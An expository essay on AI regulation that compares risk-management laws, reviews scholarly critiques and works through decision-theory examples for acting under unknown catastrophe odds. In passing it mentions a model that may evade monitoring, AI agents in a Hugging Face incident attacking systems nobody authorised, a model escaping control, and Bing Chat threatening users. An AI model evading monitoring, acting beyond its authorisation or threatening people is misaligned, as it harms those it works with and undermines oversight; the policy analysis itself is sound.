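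The American state laws most resemble company risk management. The developer decides which abilities are dangerous, picks the safeguards and reviews its own plan. California's numerical thresholds for a catastrophe only define which dangers count. They don't require quantitative risk assessment, so nobody has to calculate how likely such an event is or whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

The duty to publish adds a little democratic oversight, though much less than environmental law does. An American agency planning a dam has to publish its assessment and take comments before construction begins. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, when an objection would come too late. Environmental law also has a well-known flaw that California's law shares. An agency can fully disclose a project's harmful effects and then go ahead, and an AI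 company can accurately describe a weak safeguard and still comply.

Europe combines two of the regulatory models. Kaminski saw the draft AI Act as a clear descendant of the British approach, because it sorted AI systems into tiers and concentrated enforcement on the riskier ones. The final Act treats frontier models similarly, with a compute threshold and a central regulator that can order a recall. But within that structure, the code of practice relies on each company to manage its own risks. Kaminski also warned that sharp tiers create "cliff effects", where developers of similar systems on either side of a line have very different duties. A model just under the compute threshold could be nearly as capable as one just over it.

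Different approaches to risk regulation can conflict. Companies argue that publishing their risk assessments would make the assessments less honest. An engineer who suspects that an AI model can evade monitoring may not put this in writing if reporters and competitors will read it. As a compromise, California makes companies publish their frameworks but send summaries of their internal-use assessments only to a state office. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have kept companies' full assessments private and put selected parts in a public database. Kaminski doubts that companies will reduce risks on the public's behalf if no outsider can check, and of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires regular outside audits.

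### Harms to society as a whole

Kaminski fears that averages will hide harm to individuals, whereas Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) argues that laws written to protect individual consumers overlook damage to society. The title uses the writer Nassim Taleb's term for an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis.

Kolt doesn't expect the market to prevent such events, because AI companies pay for only a small part of the harm they might cause. For example, if an AI coding tool introduces security flaws, most of the losses fall on people who use the resulting software and have never dealt with the tool's maker. If a flaw cost each of two million people $30, the total would be $60 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $30. Victims would also struggle to prove that the tool was to blame rather than the programmer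 who failed to check its work.

Kolt found that the American and European proposals of the time did too little to address general-purpose models, criminals getting hold of powerful systems, and gradual damage to social and political institutions. One draft of the EU AI Act let the developer of a general-purpose model avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions.

Kolt blamed much of this on the Act's origins in product safety law, which focuses on whether a product injures the person using it. That test doesn't work well for a system that recommends videos. If the system learns that people with more extreme views click more predictably, it may gradually make millions of viewers slightly more extreme. No single viewer is obviously injured, but the shift could damage trust in elections and affect the result of a close one.

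Kolt's criticism still describes a gap in American law, but later legislation has made it partly out of date in Europe. The final EU Act applies directly to general-purpose models, its definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, and companies that sign the code must examine harmful manipulation. The American state laws address the worst kinds of misuse, such as weapons and cyberattacks. They do much less to protect political institutions, because they don't count damage to those as a catastrophe.

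Kolt proposes five principles, which together ask regulators to:

- look for large-scale harms before they happen;
- use several unrelated safeguards, so that one failure doesn't bring down the rest;
- choose methods that still work when AI is much more widespread;
- keep testing new rules and drop those that fail;
- give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

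The testing principle is the most unusual. A government might offer rewards to people who find dangerous flaws in AI systems, randomly assign those people to groups with different rewards, and see which group reports the most useful information. It could then plant flaws in a few systems to see whether anyone catches them. The scale principle counts against human review of AI decisions, a popular safeguard, because a system that makes millions of decisions a day would need an enormous staff to check them. Kolt would rather spend the money on automated audits and suggests letting private auditors compete to provide them, an idea close to Ball's.

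### Starting from protected interests

In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, published by Homeland Security Newswire in October 2026, a legal scholar proposes that regulation start with the people and values the law is supposed to protect. The scholar names privacy, autonomy, equality and safety as interests that AI can threaten, and says the list is not complete. Lawmakers would use these interests to work out what each organisation involved must do, whatever technology it uses. At present, the scholar writes, America mostly has separate rules for particular technologies, such as the 2025 Take It Down Act on intimate images shared without consent.

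The proposal's best example is Character.ai's role-playing chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after using it heavily, and in January 2026 Character.ai and Google agreed to settle her lawsuit. California's frontier law would not treat one such death as a catastrophe, and a test for weapons knowledge would not have revealed the danger. A law based on protecting autonomy would count exploiting a person's vulnerabilities or encouraging unhealthy dependence as harms. It could put duties on both the company that trained the model and the one that ran the chatbot, even if neither was large enough to count as a frontier developer.

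This answers Kaminski's complaint that risk regulation neglects the injured person, and it gives regulators a reason to look at harms they can't easily count. People would still disagree about what the interests mean, since they argue about autonomy as much as about fairness, and a legislature would have to decide when a friendly chatbot becomes manipulative. The advantage is that elected representatives would make more of that decision in public, leaving less of it to companies' internal documents.

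Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, also wants the law to address AI's purposes earlier. In Harvard Gazette's *Where better than universities?* (2026), she calls American law "obsessed with ex post enforcement" and wants a debate about which uses of AI to allow and which to forbid. Kaminski, by contrast, worries that ex ante rules have crowded out compensation. The two positions are compatible, because a legislature could ban a few uses in advance and still let people sue over the rest.

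### Why the remedies differ from those for catastrophe

Critics who say light-touch rules leave harms unaddressed and those who want proof of safety before release both consider the rules too weak, but they propose quite different remedies. A release licence might prevent someone from using a frontier model to make a virus. It would probably not stop a bank's program from wrongly refusing someone a loan, because a model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still judge loan applications badly. A right to appeal would help the loan applicant but would not prevent the virus.

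Kaminski points out that complex systems tend to produce many small failures and a few enormous ones that nobody can predict, and she says risk regulation is arguably well suited to precautions against large-scale dangers. Most of her criticism concerns what happens when governments use the same method for discrimination, privacy and dignity.

The remedies can even conflict. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which Kaminski cites, the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of a medical device blocked injury claims under state law. A federal approval system for AI with the same effect might make a disaster less likely but leave people with smaller injuries worse off. Anyone who accepts both critiques should therefore want an approval law to explicitly preserve injured people's right to sue.

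Both camps distrust self-assessment. Supporters of precaution want independent evaluators because a company racing its competitors has reasons to play down danger, and Kaminski doubts private assessments for much the same reason. A law that gave outsiders access to models and records would help both camps, though they would need different experts. A virologist can judge whether a model makes a pathogen easier to produce, but assessing a hiring program requires someone who understands discrimination law and how employers use the results.

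### The defence of flexible rules

Kaminski would keep risk regulation. She writes that it may be a "good-enough fit" for AI in many ways, since the harms often come from whole systems, affect many people and are hard to trace to one culprit. She also doubts that other kinds of law would fit better on their own. *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a short summary of the article in Lawfare, gives her conclusion that regulators should add to their tools and "do better than light-touch risk regulation". The additions she has in mind include individual rights, liability, conditional licences and required kill switches.

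Coglianese and Crum, a law professor and a computer scientist, offer a more positive defence in their 2025 paper *Leashes, not guardrails*. They favour "management-based" regulation, which requires a company to plan how it will find and reduce its risks, carry out the plan, check the results and correct what went wrong. They compare this to a leash, which lets a dog explore while its owner keeps hold, and fixed rules to guardrails on a road. They think AI has too many uses for fixed rules to cover them all.

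Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as an input. A program can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban might stop the developer from checking whether it has. A management-based rule would make the company look for discrimination in the results, whatever the cause. They also suggest that if an outside reviewer had examined Uber's safety plan, the company might have done more testing at night and avoided the crash in Tempe.

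Evidence from other industries counts against the view that requiring companies to plan for their own risks always produces empty paperwork. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that made factories plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness declined after regulators required food producers to identify and control their own hazards. This evidence applies less well to AI. Officials could tell whether those plans worked by measuring emissions and counting sick people, but regulators can't judge a plan for preventing catastrophes that way. For discrimination or loss of autonomy, as Kaminski argues, people don't agree on what to count.

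Coglianese and Crum acknowledge the main danger, that companies may "go through the motions" and produce a plan that nobody follows. They think some form of auditing is necessary, and that riskier systems need stricter oversight. If a way of training models had already leaked sensitive information, for example, a regulator might require more frequent monitoring or insist on approving the company's plan. They would also allow fixed rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm.

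That is much stricter than California's law, which requires no audit or approval, so their argument supports management-based rules in general better than it supports the lightest American version. It also leaves part of Kaminski's case unanswered. Better management can make a hiring program less biased, but a company's plan is a poor way to decide whether employers should use such programs at all, and it doesn't give a rejected applicant compensation or a second decision.

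## Choosing a policy when the chance of catastrophe is unknown

Even a company that manages its risks well can't decide for the public how much useful technology to give up to guard against a disaster that may never happen. Governments have to make that choice without knowing the odds. Decision theorists have developed several rules for such choices, only some of which require probabilities. The rules often agree, but adding one assumption about the future can make them recommend opposite policies.

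### An example with invented numbers

In this hypothetical example, a government chooses between light-touch rules and an approval system before anyone knows whether the next generation of models will be safe or dangerous. The payoffs below are invented, and each combines money, lives and anything else people care about.

| Policy | Models are safe | Models are dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light touch | 100 | −1,000 |
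| Approval | 80 | −100 |

Requiring approval brings less benefit if the models are safe, because useful products arrive later. It still leads to a loss of 100 if they are dangerous, because regulators miss some problems.

A policy's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If the chance of danger is 1 percent, light touch is worth 89 and approval 78.2. At 5 percent, light touch is worth 45 and approval 71. Approval yields 20 units less than light touch if the models are safe and 900 more if they are dangerous, so the policies break even when the chance of danger is 20 divided by 920, or about 2.2 percent.

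A regulator can use maximin without knowing any probabilities. The regulator picks the policy whose worst possible result is least bad, which here is approval. Because only the worst results count, maximin can be absurdly cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with another that yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin chooses the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

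Minimax regret takes missed gains into account. Regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available policy in the same future. Approval has a regret of 20 if the models are safe, and light touch has a regret of 900 if they are dangerous. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, so it also favours approval.

So far, only someone fairly confident that the chance of danger is below 2.2 percent has a reason to prefer light touch.

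### Adding a reckless rival

In another possible future, requiring approval holds back careful developers for so long that a reckless rival wins the race. People disagree about whether China would exploit such a delay, but under maximin and minimax regret, this future matters as long as it is possible.

| Policy | Models are safe | Models are dangerous | Delay lets the rival win | Worst result | Largest regret |
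| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light touch | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 | 900 |
| Approval | 80 | −100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,100 |

Under maximin the two policies now tie, since either could end at −1,000. Minimax regret favours light touch, because a government that chose approval and lost to the rival would be 1,100 worse off than if it had chosen light touch. Expected value still depends on the odds, but approval is now harder to justify. If the future in which the rival wins has a 5 percent chance, the chance that models are dangerous must exceed about 8 percent for approval to be the better choice.

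A government with no idea of the odds might treat every future as equally likely. With the original two futures, this assumption favours approval, but with three it favours light touch. Suppose an analyst then splits "models are dangerous" into two futures, one where a model helps terrorists and one where a model escapes control, and gives both the same payoffs as before. There are now four equally likely futures, and the assumption favours approval again, although only the wording of the list has changed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the assumption of equal odds essentially arbitrary, since people who don't know the probabilities have no grounds for thinking them equal.

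Maximin and minimax regret can also differ on which option is cautious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that might recover if treated with iron acetate. The treatment might also be unnecessary or useless, and it would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson valued the lake's death at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. Treating the lake could lead to both losses, −17, so maximin favours leaving it alone. Minimax regret favours treatment, because the largest regret from treating the lake is 5 and the largest from doing nothing is 7. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he prefers maximin. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits that people might miss out on. The two rules could differ in the same way on AI. If an approval system cost 20 and failed to stop any dangerous model, its worst result would be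 slightly worse than that of light touch, so maximin would rank it lower.

A regulator can also look for a policy that does tolerably well in every future, rather than the best policy. Suppose a third policy allows release after a short independent test and lets officials halt a dangerous model quickly. Its results are 90 if models are safe, −300 if they are dangerous and −200 if the rival wins. It isn't the best choice in any of the three futures, but its worst result is −300 and its largest regret is 300, so it is now the choice under both maximin and minimax regret.

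Such a compromise is easy to find with invented numbers, but a real government would need evidence that one exists. Some decisions have no middle course, such as whether to release a model's weights for anyone to download. The safest candidates are what Chisholm and Clarke call "dual purpose" policies, which do some good even if the feared harm never happens. Securing hospital computers is one, since it also protects them from ordinary criminals. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* uses decision theory to reconcile weak forms of the two principles, and offers this as a formal basis for regulatory sandboxes.

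### Sunstein's objection and Gardiner's conditions

The rival matters so much because it means approval could also lead to catastrophe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein argued that this problem is general. In its strong form, he said, the precautionary principle requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. But because strict regulation and inaction both create risks, the principle forbids every option, and Sunstein called it "literally paralyzing". In the example, a government that refused to accept any chance of −1,000 could choose neither light touch nor approval.

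Defenders of precaution reply that hardly anyone holds the principle in this form. According to Randall, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein assumes that any risk, however small, triggers precaution and that acting is usually about as risky as not acting. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and in many past cases inaction was far more dangerous than regulation. Randall accepts, though, that a precaution shouldn't raise the overall level of danger, so a regulator can't ignore the rival.

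The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle in 2006. He asks the reader to choose between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, maximin's advice to take the $50 gamble seems sensible. Gardiner built on conditions that the philosopher John Rawls had set for using maximin, and limited the rule to cases where:

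- nobody has reliable information about the probabilities;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options they reject could have unacceptable results;
- the threats they consider are realistic.

The original example meets these conditions fairly well, if people can live with a loss of 100 and don't much mind giving up 20. The version with the rival doesn't, because approval no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum. Gardiner's principle then doesn't apply. It gives no reason to prefer approval and doesn't rule out every option, so the government has to decide some other way.

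For real AI policy, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein warns that avoiding the worst case may also eliminate "miracles", such as a technology that brings enormous benefits. Suppose safe models under light touch in the two-future example were worth 5,000 instead of 100, while approval still yielded 80. Approval would still be the maximin choice, but it would have the higher expected value only if the chance of danger exceeded about 85 percent. This case is extreme because it assumes approval would lose nearly all the benefit. An approval system that delayed a new cancer drug by three months would lose much less.

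The condition that a threat be realistic prevents people from demanding precautions against anything they can imagine. Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement", as the philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes. A threat can be realistic without having a known probability if a scientific argument or a precedent supports it. The Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack, makes loss of control a more realistic threat in this sense, though it doesn't show how often serious cases would occur. The same test applies to claims about a rival, so someone who uses a rival's victory as a reason against approval should explain how a delay of a given length would bring it about.

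Some philosophers think no single rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured the common intuition behind it, and argues that a varied set of navigation practices does so better. Others argue on moral grounds for giving the worst case extra weight. Writing about climate change, Simon Caney argued that nearly all the benefits of running the risk would go to the people taking it, while others would bear the harm. His argument applies to AI insofar as a company keeps the profit from an early release and the public bears the danger. It applies less well if patients who need new medicines are among those who would gain.

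Sunstein is closer to Gardiner than the word "paralyzing" suggests. In *Laws of Fear*, he described maximin as an appealing rule for extremely bad outcomes when nobody can assign probabilities. In *Maximin* (2020), he called it a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive under four conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. The remaining difference between them is mostly about matters of fact: how much a government would lose by being cautious about AI, and whether that caution could itself cause a catastrophe.

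### Whether probability estimates mean anything

The simplest way out would be to find the probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can do this well enough to guide a government. They see only three ways of justifying an estimate to a sceptic:

- **Past cases.** Nothing on record resembles human extinction caused by AI.
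- **A theory.** Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid strike from thousands of small ones and the physics of impact. No comparable theory covers technological progress or politics.
- **Personal judgement.** A forecaster with neither records nor a theory has to guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much in judging their estimates of very unlikely events either. Imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who matches the first except that they never give a probability below 1 percent. The second might overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better.

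Their best evidence of disagreement comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38 percent. If these were the chances of danger in the two-future example, the AI expert would choose approval and the superforecaster would choose light touch. But these figures cover only extinction, and a model could be dangerous without killing everyone. The two groups' median estimates for smaller AI catastrophes also differed widely.

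The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If a dangerous model under light touch caused a loss of 1,000,000 units instead of 1,000, approval would be the better choice above about one chance in 50,000, and the superforecaster would choose it too. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile however unlikely God's existence is. They worry that a guess can make drastic policies, such as stopping AI development, look necessary.

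Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that policymakers can't do without probabilities. People who say they can't estimate the chance of an attack on the New York subway still take the train, so they must think the chance is very small. Likewise, a government with light-touch rules in the two-future example is acting as if the chance of danger were below 2.2 percent, even if it names no figure. Phillips-Robins adds that people who ignore the laws of probability can lose money whatever happens. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, is certain to lose 20 cents.

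The betting argument shows that estimates should be consistent, which is a lower standard than accuracy. The subway argument is better, because a government can't avoid choosing. But a citizen can act on a hunch about the subway without explaining it to anyone, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a state may justify limiting people's freedom, and they put the burden on whoever wants the restriction.

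But their conclusion goes further than their argument. They say governments should reject restrictions on AI development, and that such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know what would increase it. They also sensibly want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but a cautious government would ask whether those policies are enough if the risk is high. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure.

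### What forecasters have got right and wrong

Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

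| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
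| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

Short-range forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast of FrontierMath scores for 2025 was 40 percent, which was almost exactly right. Forecasts for most of the other tests were also fairly close. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, for which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. A single test is weak evidence, but hacking is an ability that regulators particularly worry about.

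These records weaken one reason for trusting the lower estimates of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who used the tournament's numbers at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. Superforecasters have since done worse than AI experts at predicting how fast AI would improve, and if they expected slow progress in 2022, that may have made their estimates of extinction too low. The experts' 3 percent could still be wrong, because a forecaster can correctly predict how capable a model will be but misjudge whether it will do harm. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, so fast technical progress hasn't yet brought equally fast change outside the laboratories.

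### Writing disasters down and pricing them

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the worst gap in current estimates is that analysts haven't imagined many of the possible disasters. They propose that an agency write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and that insurance underwriters who had no part in writing it estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. The agency would then combine their figures with data from real events, publish the result and start on another story.

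This approach comes from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing northeast. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars.

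If underwriters expected such an attack once in 200 years and put the damage at $400 billion, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year. Analysts who look only at past events would probably miss this scenario. If they had a one-in-four chance of thinking of it, they would underestimate the yearly loss by $1.5 billion on average.

Keeping the two groups apart is meant to prevent a frightening story from seeming more probable than it is. Carpenter and colleagues admit that anxious underwriters could still overestimate a disaster badly enough to make a government ban something useful, and that this is more likely in the early rounds. They also assume in their mathematics that the underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor argue that everyone estimating AI risk may err in the same direction. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers were mainly asked to estimate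 the losses if the bomb went off, so it is a much weaker precedent for estimating how likely an attack is, which is the harder part for AI.

The stories may be more useful than the numbers because each one includes steps at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In the subway story, an AI company could flag the request for a cheap poison, and police could check which laboratories had the ingredients. A government could take both precautions without deciding whether the attack was a one-in-200-year or a one-in-2,000-year event.

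### How officials turn uncertainty into procedure

The European Commission issued guidance on the precautionary principle in February 2000. Under this guidance, officials should begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as they can get, including how uncertain it is. Politicians then decide whether the risk is acceptable. If they act, their measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with those taken in similar cases. Politicians should also weigh the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, review the measures as the science develops, and decide who must produce the missing evidence.

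Under this guidance, an official would have to consider the rival, because its victory is a possible harm from acting. The official also couldn't demand zero risk, because the Commission rules that out as an aim. The review requirement favours measures that a government can relax later. But the guidance doesn't include a decision rule like maximin or expected value, so two governments could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

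American regulators rely more on numbers. When they can't calculate a benefit, they can use break-even analysis, working out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has an unknown benefit between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worthwhile even at the bottom of that range.

For an approval system, officials could calculate the break-even probability of catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system costs $10 billion a year in delays and paperwork, that a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, and that approval would prevent half of catastrophes. The system would pay for itself if the yearly chance of catastrophe without it were at least 1 percent. If it prevented only one in ten, the chance would have to be at least 5 percent, so a regulator's skill at spotting dangerous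 models can matter as much as the danger itself. Officials would then need to decide only whether the true chance is above or below the break-even figure, which is easier than estimating the chance exactly.

In 2022, Phillips-Robins found no public federal attempt to estimate the costs and benefits of regulating misaligned AI. He proposed that agencies try to quantify catastrophic risks but also justify their decisions in words, since multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss can easily produce a badly wrong estimate. He also wanted agencies to stop ignoring risks just because their probability fell below an arbitrary threshold.

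Break-even analysis fails when the range of uncertainty is too wide. Sunstein imagines a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more, so comparing them can't show whether to regulate it. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide for regulators, suggested that agencies short of data might defer a decision while they gathered more, but warned that delay has costs. In principle an agency could compare those costs with the value of better data, but Sunstein points out that it usually can't do so without the information it would be waiting for.

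## Whether to act now or wait for better evidence

A government that can't estimate the chance of catastrophe may prefer to learn more before it decides. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the difficulty with waiting the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

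Several AI companies faced a small version of the dilemma in 2025. Their tests couldn't rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies had no proof of danger either, so they released the models with extra safeguards.

The evidence dilemma resembles the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in 1980. In Amodei's summary, people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. At first a government could easily change the technology but doesn't know what to change. By the time it knows, companies and their customers have organised their work around the technology. The evidence dilemma is mainly about knowledge, and Collingridge adds that control gets harder as knowledge improves.

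### What a delay is worth

The case for waiting depends on how much regulators would learn by delaying and whether a mistake can be undone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 90 percent chance of being safe. A safe model earns 10 in each of two periods. A dangerous one causes a loss of 150 if anyone releases it, and nobody can recall it.

Releasing the model now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3. That is better than never releasing it, so a government that had to decide once and for all would allow the release.

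But the government could also hold the model for one period and study it. If the study shows whether the model is safe, the government releases only a safe model, which has one period left to earn money, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10, or 9. If the study reveals nothing, the government keeps the model off the market, because releasing it in the second period would be worth 9 − 15, or −6. Holding the model is therefore worth 9 times the chance that the study shows whether it is safe. This is better than immediate release, which is worth 3, if that chance is more than one third.

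| Version | Release now | Hold for one period | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of 150, no recall | 3 | 9 × the chance of learning the truth | Hold, if that chance exceeds one third |
| Loss of 20, no recall | 16 | At most 9 | Release |
| Loss of 75 in each period of use, recall possible after the first | 10.5 | At most 9 | Release |

In the last version, a dangerous model would do as much harm as before if it stayed in use for both periods, but officials notice the danger and withdraw the model after the first. Being able to reverse the decision is enough to make early release the better choice.

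Economists call the benefit of deciding later, with better information, option value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in 1974, when they analysed whether to develop natural land that nobody could later restore. Unlike maximin, it doesn't depend on giving the worst case special weight, so even someone who cares only about average results should sometimes hold back from an irreversible step.

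The calculation now depends on two unknown probabilities instead of one, because the government must also guess how likely the study is to succeed. If the government learns nothing during the delay, the delay is worth zero in the first version, which is worse than releasing the model. People who want a delay therefore need to explain how they would use it, and Amodei writes that this was always the question about the pause that some proposed in 2023.

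### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) worked out what option value implies for a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. Every year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will ever happen.

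A sector should switch to the new technology once the gain from using it today exceeds μ × λ × η × L. Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would appear if it is, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and L is the lasting loss if it can't. As μ falls, sectors with larger potential losses can switch too.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated this with a 20 percent initial chance of disaster. They assumed that a disaster, if it came, would appear after 20 years on average, that half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to abandon it, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. On these numbers, the estimated chance of disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and about 3 percent after 40. If the new technology improved by 2.6 percent a year, against 2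 percent for the old one, adoption on the best path would take about 40 years to reach every sector. If the new technology improved by 3.8 percent a year, it would take almost 60.

Perhaps surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, the damage it can do grows with its abilities. For example, a model that writes better software might also write better cyberattacks. Second, when future benefits are enormous, a short delay gives up only a small share of them. But sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the output should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

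Private companies would adopt the technology too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A government could slow them with a tax set separately for each sector. If it doesn't know enough to set those taxes, it could open the low-risk sectors first and keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the danger looks small enough.

The figures of 40 and 60 years come from one set of assumptions, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions cautiously. The most doubtful assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harms are discovered only through use.

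Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 10 per period but causes damage of 50 if it is harmful, and officials put the chance of harm at 30 percent. Adopting it now loses 5 on average in the first period. But officials learn from its use whether it is harmful, and if they can withdraw it, they will keep it only if it is harmless, which adds 7 on average in the second period. The total is a gain of 2, so officials should adopt it even though they expect a loss at first. If laboratory tests could identify harm just as reliably, waiting would be worth 7, because officials would avoid the first-period loss. The case for early use therefore depends on laboratory tests being worse than actual use at finding the harm.

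Gans compared each kind of learning with a situation in which officials learn nothing.

| | Officials learn from use | Officials learn in the laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can be withdrawn | Adopt faster | No change |
| AI can't be withdrawn | Slower if the odds look good, possibly faster if they look bad | Slower if the odds look good, no change if they look bad |

Surprisingly, learning by doing may lead officials to adopt AI faster even when they think the odds are bad and can't reverse the decision. They would never allow adoption if they had no chance to learn, but a small trial could give them enough confidence to expand. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* likewise recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can identify harms while the damage is still limited.

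This works only if a small trial does little damage. In Gans's model, using AI in a tenth of the economy causes at most a tenth of the harm. That assumption is reasonable for an AI teaching assistant that makes students lazy, but not for AI that helps people make pathogens, because one person with a working pathogen could cause most of the harm that a thousand could.

The two kinds of learning also suit different risks. Gans says laboratory tests work when conditions in the laboratory match those outside, as with drugs. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response. For example, AI that makes school assessments harder to run may discourage students at first and then give them new ways to learn, which no laboratory could show in advance. But a test can measure a model's ability to break into computers before anyone releases it. Most of the dangers that the frontier laws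 cover can be tested this way, and they are also the hardest to reverse, so Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay applies better to them. Gans's argument is stronger for education, employment and ordinary business use.

### When the demand for evidence leads to neglect

Both economic models assume that governments see the evidence that exists. Casper and colleagues argue that governments often don't, because they receive a biased sample of it. For example, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found in February 2023 that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Some harms are also easier to study than others. Researchers can quickly find and train away a model's openly hostile remarks about a group of people, while subtler prejudices remain.

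A good record can be misleading too. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected warnings about it. The people producing the evidence may also have conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which most of the academic computer scientists had worked for a large technology company or received money from one.

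They support this with two historical cases. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. In each case companies gained from the delay. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of denial, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

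These cases show how an industry can misuse a call for evidence, but they are an imperfect guide to AI. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing good evidence. For catastrophic AI risks, much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Casper and colleagues also chose cases where the warnings proved right, and a fair test would include some false alarms.

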